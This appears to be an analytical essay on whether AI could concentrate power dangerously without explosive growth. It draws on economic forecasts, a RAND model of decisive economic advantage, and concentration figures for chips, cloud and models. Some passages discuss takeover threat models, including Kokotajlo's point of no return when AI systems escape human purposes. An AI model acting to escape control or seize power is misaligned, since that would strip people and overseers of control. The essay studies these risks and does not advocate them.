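# Dangerous concentration of power from AI without explosive growth

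## What concentrated power means when growth stays ordinary

Artificial intelligence could concentrate power by letting one actor or a small group do things that used to take the cooperation of many people. Governments need soldiers, police officers, officials and taxpayers, and companies need staff. These people can refuse, strike, leak or quit, which has always limited what leaders can do. That limit weakens if AI systems take over enough of the work. Researchers who study this worry that a few people could end up making the decisions that matter, with everyone else having lost the means to object.

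AI could concentrate power dangerously while the economy grows at two or three per cent a year, and anyone waiting for explosive growth would then see nothing unusual. Many accounts of how this could happen instead describe a sudden event in which a laboratory's AI systems begin to improve themselves, the laboratory pulls far ahead of its rivals within months, and economic growth surges.

### Power, and the tests for an extreme case

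In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), the AI governance researchers Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They drew on the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability of carrying out one's own will despite resistance. Power in this sense is relative, so an army that doubles in size gains no power over a neighbour whose army has also doubled.

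Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme only if it meets three conditions together:

1. AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or informational.
2. The actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people.
3. The loss becomes entrenched, so that those who lost power have no workable means of taking it back.

A company that earns enormous profits from AI meets the first condition but may meet neither of the other two. A president who uses AI surveillance to jail opponents does not meet the third if voters or generals could still remove the president. Stead and Hobbs accept that repressive governments and severe inequality already do great harm without AI. They reserve "extreme" for cases that nobody could later put right.

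The conditions do not include speed or economic growth. An actor may gain a lead in AI gradually as small advantages reinforce one another, rapidly if AI begins to improve itself, or instantly by hacking or seizing someone else's systems.

The third condition is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe that a loss is permanent until long afterwards. Observers can, however, check whether the things that used to undo concentrated power still work. Stead and Hobbs list several: leaders have depended on a coalition of officers and officials who could turn on them, ordinary people have been able to withhold their labour, foreign rivals have applied pressure, and rulers have died. The definition is also vague about scale. A takeover of one country would disempower most people there but leave most of humanity unaffected, so an assessment has to state which population it refers to.

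### Three meanings of "no explosion"

People who say that AI will bring "no explosion" may be denying an intelligence explosion, explosive growth, or a discontinuity. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress that begins when AI systems do the work of improving AI. Explosive growth is economic output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the usual rate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) uses the same benchmark. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity far above its past trend.

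Self-reinforcing AI progress, sudden jumps in capability and explosive economic growth can easily occur separately. AI progress can feed on itself along a smooth curve, with each doubling a little quicker than the last and no single jump. One new training method can raise a test score abruptly without leading to further progress. Economic growth could climb from 3% to 30% over fifteen years without any one year standing out. The relevant case here is the smooth-growth scenario, in which output and productivity stay near their past trends however fast AI capabilities improve.

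Late 2026 looks like that scenario so far. AI models now settle famous open problems in mathematics. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, and they cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Yet output per hour in American business outside farming was only 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it reports an annualised rate. Productivity rose by about 0.9% in that quarter, which would come to 3.6% if it kept up that pace for a full year.

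AI may not have contributed much to either figure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found a boom in data-centre investment but only small effects on aggregate productivity. They think the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. This is consistent with *Firm Data on AI*, a survey by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% in total over the next three.

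### What economists forecast

Most economists expect AI capabilities to advance a lot without economic growth rising much. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI industry and policy experts, forecasters with strong track records, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial AI advances by 2030 and US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with a usual medium-run baseline of 2.0%.

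The survey also covered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same project, the 69 economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average. The survey closed in February 2026 and AI has advanced a lot since, so the 14% may be out of date. If the rapid scenario came true, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year, though they were far from sure, with 80% ranges for 2050 running from 1% to 7%. This conditional forecast should hold up better than the 14% because it does not depend on guessing the pace of AI. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

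Moll and Imas are more optimistic, but they still consider growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They treat 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they decline to call it a forecast. They argue that explosive growth requires several conditions to hold at once. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on whatever is automated. Someone must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much value. AI must also automate research well enough to make technology itself grow explosively.

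Much of this caution rests on the idea of bottlenecks. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the economy as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (how easily more of one task makes up for less of another) of 0.5. A simple calculation with that value illustrates the effect. If AI made half of all work free and the amount of the other half stayed fixed, total output would double and then stop rising. If every displaced worker moved into the remaining half, output would quadruple. Spread over fifteen years, those gains come to about 4.7% and 9.7% a year. Physical tasks also hold back research, and faster innovation adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in all three of the paper's scenarios. Korinek and colleagues warn that this is probably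 a lower bound, since the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

| Forecast or scenario | Output | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, economists' overall view | Growth of 2.5% a year | Slight fall in the share of adults in the labour force |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, if AI progress is rapid | Growth of 3.5% a year | By 2050 the richest tenth hold 80% of wealth, and labour force participation falls from 62% to 55% |
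| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | GDP in 2030 1.6% above a world without AI | Labour share falls |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | GDP in 2030 8.3% higher | Labour share falls |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | GDP in 2030 32% higher, growth reaching 15% a year | Labour share falls from 60% to 45% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and they leave out advances in robotics altogether.

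Some published estimates are lower and others are higher. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put it at 0.5 to 1.3 points. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that both estimates used the same formula with different inputs. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) describes a model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. By contrast, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute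 for human labour.

The right-hand column of the table matters more than the middle one for the question of power. In the economists' rapid case, growth would be 3.5%, typical of a good decade, which the United States last had in 1992–2001. Wealth would gradually shift towards the rich, and millions of people would leave the workforce. That would still fall far short of an extreme concentration of power. The richest tenth of Americans last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939, and the country had meaningful elections then.

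### Whether GDP would show the loss of control

*Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that economic growth is a poor guide to when the important moment arrives. It was a response to AI forecasters, who often defined the speed of AI progress by world output. In a definition Kokotajlo attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, a "slow takeoff" means that output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years takes about 19% growth a year, so even a slow takeoff is far outside the smooth-growth scenario.

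Kokotajlo cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He had in mind mainly AI systems that escape human purposes, but his argument is about timing and also applies to human rulers. Faster growth and the point of no return would each follow from certain AI capabilities after some delay. Because the capabilities and the delays may differ, expecting the two events to coincide requires a reason. The point of no return could come years before growth picks up, at the same time, or years after.

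Of his reasons for expecting an early loss of control, the argument from delay has held up best. To speed up a whole economy, firms must design products, build factories and displace incumbents, while a political or military takeover might need none of that. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. Firm surveys and productivity figures from 2026 support the claim about the economy. The claim about takeovers is unproven, because armies and ministries also absorb technology slowly. In AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

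His argument from cost has held up less well. He wrote that new capabilities appear first in very expensive systems, so a political faction could afford an adviser that costs a million dollars a day, but nobody could automate the economy at that price. AI companies now put new capabilities almost immediately into products with hundreds of millions of users, which shrinks any private head start. The argument still applies where developers keep their best systems to themselves. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public. Kokotajlo's related worry, that rival superpowers might hoard AI and so keep it out of the economy, also depends on whether the best systems are kept private.

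Two more of Kokotajlo's scenarios require runaway AI progress, so they cannot show that power could become concentrated while growth stays ordinary. Others concern outright catastrophe rather than concentrated power. His remaining evidence is historical. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. This is good evidence that conquest does not require fast growth. It is weaker evidence of how quickly AI could lead to similar dominance, and Kokotajlo calls the analogy far from perfect.

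He considers the objection that growth should speed up first, because there are many more ways to be useful than to seize power. He replies that if faster growth requires automating, say, 30% of what people do, then the tasks needed for at least one route past the point of no return have probably been automated by then too. The 30% is illustrative, and the reply shows only that growth may speed up too late to serve as a warning. He agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a better gauge, though it wouldn't show whether one firm or ten hold that value.

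Another weakness of GDP is that it is a total, so world output can grow by 3% whether the gains go to everyone or to one company. Measured growth also depends on what people spend money on. If an automated industry grows by 30% a year and takes 20% of spending, while everything else grows by 1%, the economy grows by 6.8%. If the industry's products become so cheap that they take only 5% of spending, growth falls to about 2.5%, even though automation has not slowed. Epoch AI notes that real GDP growth could even fall under full automation.

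Productivity figures are still useful for tracking one route to concentrated power, in which firms replace workers with cheaper machines. If this were happening across the economy, output per hour should be climbing quickly. It is growing at 2.1%, so replacement on that scale probably hasn't happened yet. The figures are not evidence about who commands the police or controls the news.

### Where the main camps disagree

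Those most worried about speed tie the danger to an intelligence explosion. In 80,000 Hours' hypothetical scenario, an AI matches human researchers in 2029, its capabilities then grow very rapidly, and by 2035 a handful of executives steer a government council that few outsiders can understand, let alone oppose. The explosion in this scenario gives one developer a lead that others cannot close and leaves institutions no time to adapt. 80,000 Hours also lists ways for power to stay spread out: the explosion may never happen or may fizzle out, trailing developers may catch up, and competition may keep giving everyone access to better models. The guide also treats the falling value of human labour as a separate cause of concentration.

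Others think that automation alone is enough to concentrate power. They argue that a ruler or an owner listens to people largely because their work, taxes and service are useful, and stops listening when AI supplies the same things. Stead and Hobbs include this "human redundancy" among the ways power becomes entrenched, and writers on gradual disempowerment base their whole account on it. It could happen without any company having a decisive lead, because ten rival AI companies could sell ten governments the means to do without their citizens. But it would require very extensive automation, including of soldiering and administration, and the finding that nine in ten executives have seen no effect on employment suggests that most of this automation is yet to come.

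In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden break. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that deployment will take decades even if capabilities advance quickly, because it depends on how fast habits, organisations and laws change. Society therefore has many chances to intervene. But their original essay lists concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding among the large systemic risks. It holds that these matter far more than the catastrophic risks if AI is normal technology, since they come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests. They think such risks are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, whereas Stead and Hobbs describe an irreversible loss. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

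*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. That seems logically right, because the case for normality also depends on institutions using the extra time. They might do so, since slow change leaves room to legislate, imitate the leader and organise, or they might let the time pass because no single year looks like an emergency.

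No single index covers every kind of power, so evidence on that point has to come from particular kinds. The discussion starts with countries and the model of decisive economic advantage, which describes when economic feedback would widen one country's lead until its rivals could no longer restore the balance. Control over chips, computing capacity and AI models comes next, followed by the political weight of workers and taxpayers, the number of people that armies and police forces still need, and how far a few owners control what the public knows and believes. These topics are needed to judge how gains in one area might lead to gains in another, and whether earlier concentrations of power offer any guide. The safeguards come last, because a law triggered only by a sudden jump in capability or output may never take effect if power shifts a little every year.

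## How to tell whether one country's lead will fade or widen

A country that leads in AI pulls further ahead only if it advances faster than other countries can copy it. Accelerating economic growth could have that effect and would be obvious in the national accounts. The lead could also grow because using AI improves the AI and earns money to buy more of it, and this loop might be much harder to see.

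### Why equal growth keeps the ratio fixed

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson starts with ordinary exponential growth, where a country keeps the same relative lead if it grows at the same rate as everyone else. American output is about eight times British output, and it will still be eight times as large in a century if both economies grow at 2% a year, or both at 5%.

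The ratio between two economies' sizes changes if growth is faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Davidson thinks AI that could do all mental and physical work might cause this, because an economy could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. In his illustrative formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose an economy eight times the size of its rival starts growing at 2% a year, so that the rival grows at 0.25%. After 25 years the larger economy has doubled, the smaller has grown by about 7%, and the ratio has risen from 8 to 15. For one country to produce nearly all of world output, though, its output would eventually have to double every couple of years, so the argument cannot work in the smooth-growth scenario.

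Even with accelerating growth, trade makes it harder for the leading country to widen its lead. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can keep widening its lead. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, and he thinks the United States alone could reach that share with gains like Britain's in the industrial revolution. Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. Davidson thinks a leader might accept that harm for a while, or decouple slowly.

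Davidson finds copying a more convincing objection. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Rivals can also hack a developer, train their own models on the outputs of its systems, or buy a robot and take it apart. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, and much of the new machinery would come from places that already have factories and workers, such as Germany. Stopping all this would take a large government effort against the interests of the country's own firms. Davidson can imagine an American-led alliance making that effort to outgrow authoritarian states, or a small group doing so after seizing control of the United States. In either case the country's companies would lose some of their freedom to sell, so competition at home helps keep a national lead from lasting.

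Davidson also thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. A firm with $1 trillion of equipment and a monopoly on the best AI would need to double its equipment every month for nine months to exceed the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital elsewhere.

### How a lead could feed on itself

If the leading country keeps growing faster than a follower, its lead widens. The follower can close the gap if it can copy whatever makes the leader faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower to find when copying would be too slow to restore the balance, leaving the leader with a decisive economic advantage.

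The model follows three gaps. The technology gap measures how much better the leader's AI systems are, the deployment gap how much more AI it puts to work, and the hardware gap how much more it has in chips, data centres and energy supply. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means equality, and doubling a gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one. The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Once that fades, these forces decide what happens:

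- The follower catches up by copying, buying and building. This changes the technology gap at rate λx, the deployment gap at λz and the hardware gap at λh. The rates are negative when a gap shrinks, and a rate of −0.15 a year halves a gap in about 4.6 years.
- Using AI improves it, at rate β, because developers learn from systems in use.
- Better AI leads to wider use, at rate ρ.
- Higher income pays for more hardware, at rate μ.

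If λx is positive, a technology lead widens by itself, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. Sytsma's main result is that a lead can widen even when λx is negative and technology spreads to the follower.

With plentiful hardware, only technology and deployment matter. Suppose the deployment gap is 1. Learning widens the technology gap at rate β, while copying narrows it at |λx| times its size, so it settles at β/|λx|. A technology gap of that size widens the deployment gap at rate βρ/|λx|, while catch-up narrows it at rate |λz|. The lead therefore widens if

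βρ > λxλz

Both rates on the right are negative, so their product is positive.

When hardware is scarce, an economy can run only as much AI as its chips and data centres allow, so the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap. Better AI now raises income, income buys hardware, hardware lets the economy run more AI, and running more AI improves it. The lead widens if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The rate μ also appears on the right because extra hardware raises income, which helps pay for more hardware and so slows the follower's catch-up.

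Sytsma gives illustrative values for several cases. In the "development flywheel", technology spreads fairly fast but the links between use and improvement are very strong. In the "stable gap", technology spreads more slowly and the links are much weaker. The last four rows of the table show the results of putting Sytsma's values into the equations.

| | Development flywheel | Stable gap |
|---|---|---|
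| λx, λz and λh | −0.20 each | −0.15 each |
| β | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| ρ | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| μ | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | 0.81 > 0.04, so the lead widens | 0.08 > 0.0225, so the lead widens |
| Eventual speed | Gap doubles in about 1 year | Gap doubles in about 5 years |
| Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | 0.09 > 0.02, so the lead widens | 0.01 < 0.015, so the lead fades |
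| Eventual speed | Gap doubles in about 4.5 years | Gap halves in about 32 years |

Scarce hardware slows the flywheel but makes the stable gap fade instead of widen. Even then, about two-thirds of the lead would remain after 20 years, so an observer could easily mistake it for a permanent one. If β were a little above 0.3 instead of 0.2, the stable gap would widen even with scarce hardware.

### What the simulations found

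Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about 21% of them. In about 51%, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, and in the other 28% the gap was widening more slowly. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the hundredfold cases.

These proportions depend heavily on the parameter ranges. Sytsma drew λx from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion, and in this model every such run diverges. The roughly 1,500 runs without one are a better guide to a world of gradual progress. The lead faded in more than half of those, and only 82, about 5%, reached a hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in scarce hardware caused the gap in 80 of those 82 runs.

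A hundredfold gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower, which is not smooth growth. Even a fivefold gap would take about eight points. The milder diverging runs do fit ordinary growth. Their average gap after 20 years was 1.3-fold, which would result from the leader growing at 3.3% a year and the follower at 2%. Sytsma counts these as decisive advantages because the gap is still widening. That seems too generous, since the definition also requires that the follower be unable to restore the balance, and a follower with three-quarters of the leader's income has plenty of options for doing so.

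Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's chips and slows its research and investment. At medium strength, it averted 67.5% of the hundredfold gaps that arose without an intelligence explosion, but only 6.2% of those that involved one. "Ecosystem containment", which limits how widely the leader can sell its AI in other countries, averted 14.5% and 0.6% of these gaps, respectively. Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully.

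The 67.5% figure should not reassure a follower much. It rests on about 80 runs and assumes that the policy works and costs nothing. A country with a fifth of the leader's income would have to cut off the leader's supply of chips, whereas in the best-known case of export controls on AI chips, the current leader, the United States, restricts sales to China. In the flywheel case with scarce hardware, the lead still widens under medium-strength denial, but the gap takes about 13 years to double instead of about 4.5.

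### How much depends on the assumptions

The decisive-advantage model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so people never become a bottleneck. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two extremes, one in which AI agents do tasks at least as well as people and another in which AI only assists them. The decisive-advantage model is at the first extreme. The model's appendix shows that a lead can still widen under imperfect substitution, but only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour is above 1. In that case, extra AI counts almost in full once an economy uses a great deal of it.

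Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. If people keep some tasks that AI cannot do, the same value would apply between AI and human labour. Suppose AI already supplies four times as much labour as people do. With perfect substitution, 1% more AI adds 0.8% to effective labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, it adds only 0.2%, and the effect keeps shrinking as AI expands. If this cut β to a fifth of its assumed value, the stable gap would fade even with plentiful hardware (0.016 against 0.0225). The flywheel would still widen with plentiful hardware (0.16 against 0.04), but would narrowly fail to widen with scarce hardware (0.018 against 0.02). Whether people remain a bottleneck therefore matters at least as much as the size of the initial lead.

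Nobody has good estimates of β and ρ. Sytsma let each vary between 0 and 1 and acknowledges that there is no precedent to base the values on. The model also keeps the catch-up rates constant as the gap widens, although a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catch-up were stronger at larger gaps, some leads that widen forever in the model would level off at a large but finite size. The model has only two economies and no trade in goods between them, so it cannot address Davidson's point about trading blocs.

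The model also leaves out who gets the income inside each country. A country could gain a decisive economic advantage while its politics stayed open and competitive. Stead and Hobbs's conditions would hold only if a small group also controlled what that country does with its advantage.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

A lead can be measured in time as well as income. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that AI would progress gradually and in many places at once, like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a great power of the industrial era could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of four months to three years should be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one that lets its holder dominate the world. A project could build such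 a lead by using everyone's public ideas and keeping its own secret. It would then always know more than any single rival, even if it didn't invent more than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo put the chance of one project getting into that position at 30% or more.

He later retracted a central step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the ideas that drive the leader's progress are public, everyone speeds up together and the lead in time shrinks. Secret ideas equal to three years of progress at the old pace equal less than four months of progress at ten times that pace.

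Kokotajlo still thought that a shorter lead is enough for a decisive advantage when progress is faster, and that leads of a few months to three years are common. He also thought a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research when progress began to speed up could probably gain such an advantage. He imagined it taking over a government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting one.

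At the pace of the industrial revolution, the same reasoning requires a lead of about 30 years, and no country is close to that far ahead in AI. But because AI capabilities can advance faster than the economy grows, a lead of a few months might matter in cyberattacks or weapons long before it affected incomes.

### What current figures show

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, considers whether AI could bring a second Great Divergence, like the one in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. It leaves out AI that could do everything people can, and collects estimates of AI's effect on GDP ranging from about 1% to more than 45%. It ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third, but does not model what would make the lead last. *The Revolution of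 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President, repeats the comparison. Both documents call for American dominance, which the Council expects to achieve partly through technology exports. On Davidson's account, exports are one of the main ways a country loses its lead.

America's lead is widest in private investment. Its companies attracted $285.9 billion for AI in 2025, against $12.4 billion for Chinese companies, a ratio of 23 to 1 (The Next Web, 2026). That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the Chinese state also funds AI. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* cites an estimate that state funds have put about $184 billion into Chinese AI companies since 2000. The Council of Economic Advisers reports an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending on AI for 2025 alone. Including that spending lowers the ratio to about 4 to 1, before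 counting any American public money.

All this spending has produced only a small lead in released models. The best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to *Inside the AI Index* (2026) from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, and the two countries had swapped places several times since early 2025. Technology may therefore be spreading faster than in any of Sytsma's simulations, where the fastest rate, −0.30, halves a technology gap in 2.3 years. If gaps now halve in a year, λx is about −0.69, and the stable gap would fade even with plentiful hardware (0.08 against 0.10), though the flywheel would still widen. Test scores for released models are an imperfect measure, however, because they leave out anything developers have not released.

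Other countries also put AI and robots to work faster than the United States does. China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in the latest annual count, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* ranks the United States 21st in the world for AI use, with 31.3% of working-age people using it, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates.

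However, foreign use can also strengthen the leader. The United States accounts for only 19% of ChatGPT's web traffic, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, so an American company can learn from the 81% that comes from abroad. Sytsma's model leaves this out because it links each country's learning to its own use of AI. Wide adoption abroad is therefore weaker evidence of a fading lead than it seems.

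### Countries without frontier AI

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is widening in percentage points but barely changing as a ratio. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) found that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. By the first quarter of 2026, the figures were 27.5% and 15.4%. The difference grew from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points, but the ratio, which is what Sytsma's equations use, rose only from 1.75 to 1.79. Many countries cannot catch up without better infrastructure. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet access or computing needed to use AI.

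The income gap that results from a delay depends on how fast the leader is growing. A country that stays ten years behind a leader growing at 3% a year has an income about a quarter lower than the leader's. If the leader grows at 30% a year, the follower's income is about 93% lower. So in the smooth-growth scenario, countries can fall behind in AI without becoming much poorer than the leader.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that 193 countries without a frontier AI developer could keep growing at ordinary rates and still lose their influence over world affairs. He assumes that AI keeps advancing quickly and that American developers take most of the gains, so much of his argument depends on rapid growth at the frontier. But he also points to cyber defence and financial trading, where the second-best system may lose to the best one, and that could happen at any growth rate.

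Recent events support Leicht's argument that access can stop. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model to an initial list of users that included no firm or government outside the United States, and Washington intervened when the company planned to widen access. By late May a few American firms had a two-month head start. The government later used export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, cutting off most of the world from Claude Fable 5, then the leading model. Such short delays would not create a decisive economic advantage, but they show that the United States can block the spread of its best AI.

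Leicht advises middle-sized economies against answering this with protected national AI industries. Their other firms would have to use worse AI systems, so they would lose customers abroad and then need protection themselves. He wants governments to bargain for access to frontier AI and help their economies use it well. This would probably leave these countries richer, but they would depend more on foreign suppliers. Their bargaining power would be weak if a few companies or one government could refuse them all at once.

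## How to measure control over chips, computing capacity and AI models

Refusing to sell something gives a company power only if its customers cannot get it elsewhere. The usual first check is market share. Supplying AI involves several industries. Some companies design chips, others manufacture them, cloud companies install them in data centres and rent out the computing capacity (compute), laboratories use it to train models, and people use the models through chatbots and other products. Some of these industries are close to monopolies, while others have a dozen serious competitors.

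### The concentration index

Competition authorities summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, roughly the score of five or six equal firms.

Squaring market shares gives the largest firm disproportionate weight. A firm with 83% of a market contributes 83² = 6,889 points. How the other 17% is divided hardly changes the total, since a single rival holding all of it would add only 289 points.

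Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by sales value in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI puts its share of all AI computing power at just over 60%, which would contribute about 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The figures differ partly because the first covers one quarter's sales and the second covers all the chips available. Sales value also depends on which prices are used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's own chips at what Google pays its suppliers. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so its customers pay about four times what the products cost it to supply. Sales value is therefore better for measuring who earns the money, while computing power is better for judging who could manage without Nvidia.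 Epoch AI found that Google owns more AI compute than any other company, thanks to chips it designed itself, so it could largely do so.

### Shares along the supply chain

Manufacturing is even more concentrated than design. Taiwan's TSMC had 72.5% of the market for making other companies' chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, and the index for the whole market is about 5,350. That market includes simpler chips for phones and household goods. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and that share alone would add 8,100 points to an index for those chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print them, according to *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* by the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025).

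TSMC has competitors in the newest generation of chips. Intel and Samsung both had "2-nanometre" products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But advanced manufacturing capacity is scarce everywhere, and a competitor whose factories are full cannot take on many of TSMC's customers, even if its technology is good.

Cloud services look much more competitive. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon had 26% of worldwide spending in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. No other company had more than 4%. The index is about 1,360, well under the threshold, and it is falling. The three leaders' contribution fell from 1,410 points to 1,293 in a year because Amazon lost three percentage points of share. SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time.

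These figures cover ordinary business computing as well as AI. Ownership of AI compute, by contrast, is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's count, because Meta is one of the four largest owners.

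Sales figures for frontier models are hard to compare because developers count revenue differently. When a partner such as a cloud company sells access to a model, Anthropic books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI booked only 20% of it before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Compute use is a more consistent measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates it for five American developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges, so DeepMind may well have used more than OpenAI.

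The index among those five is about 2,220, slightly above the 2,000 that five equal firms would score. Adding the Chinese laboratories would lower it.

| Layer | Measure | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Sales value, early 2026 | Nvidia 83% | At least 6,889 |
| Chip design | Computing power | Nvidia over 60% | Over 3,600 |
| Chip manufacture | Revenue, mid-2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | About 5,350 |
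| Cloud services | Spending, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,360 |
| Frontier models | Compute used by five laboratories, end of 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19% | About 2,220 |

Control is hardest to measure for the products that people use. OpenAI serves around one billion users, but user counts can't be converted directly into market shares because many people use more than one chatbot. Businesses often access models through a cloud company instead. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power* argues that Microsoft, Amazon and Google dominate this form of distribution, and that cloud credits and bundled services make it harder for start-ups to leave them.

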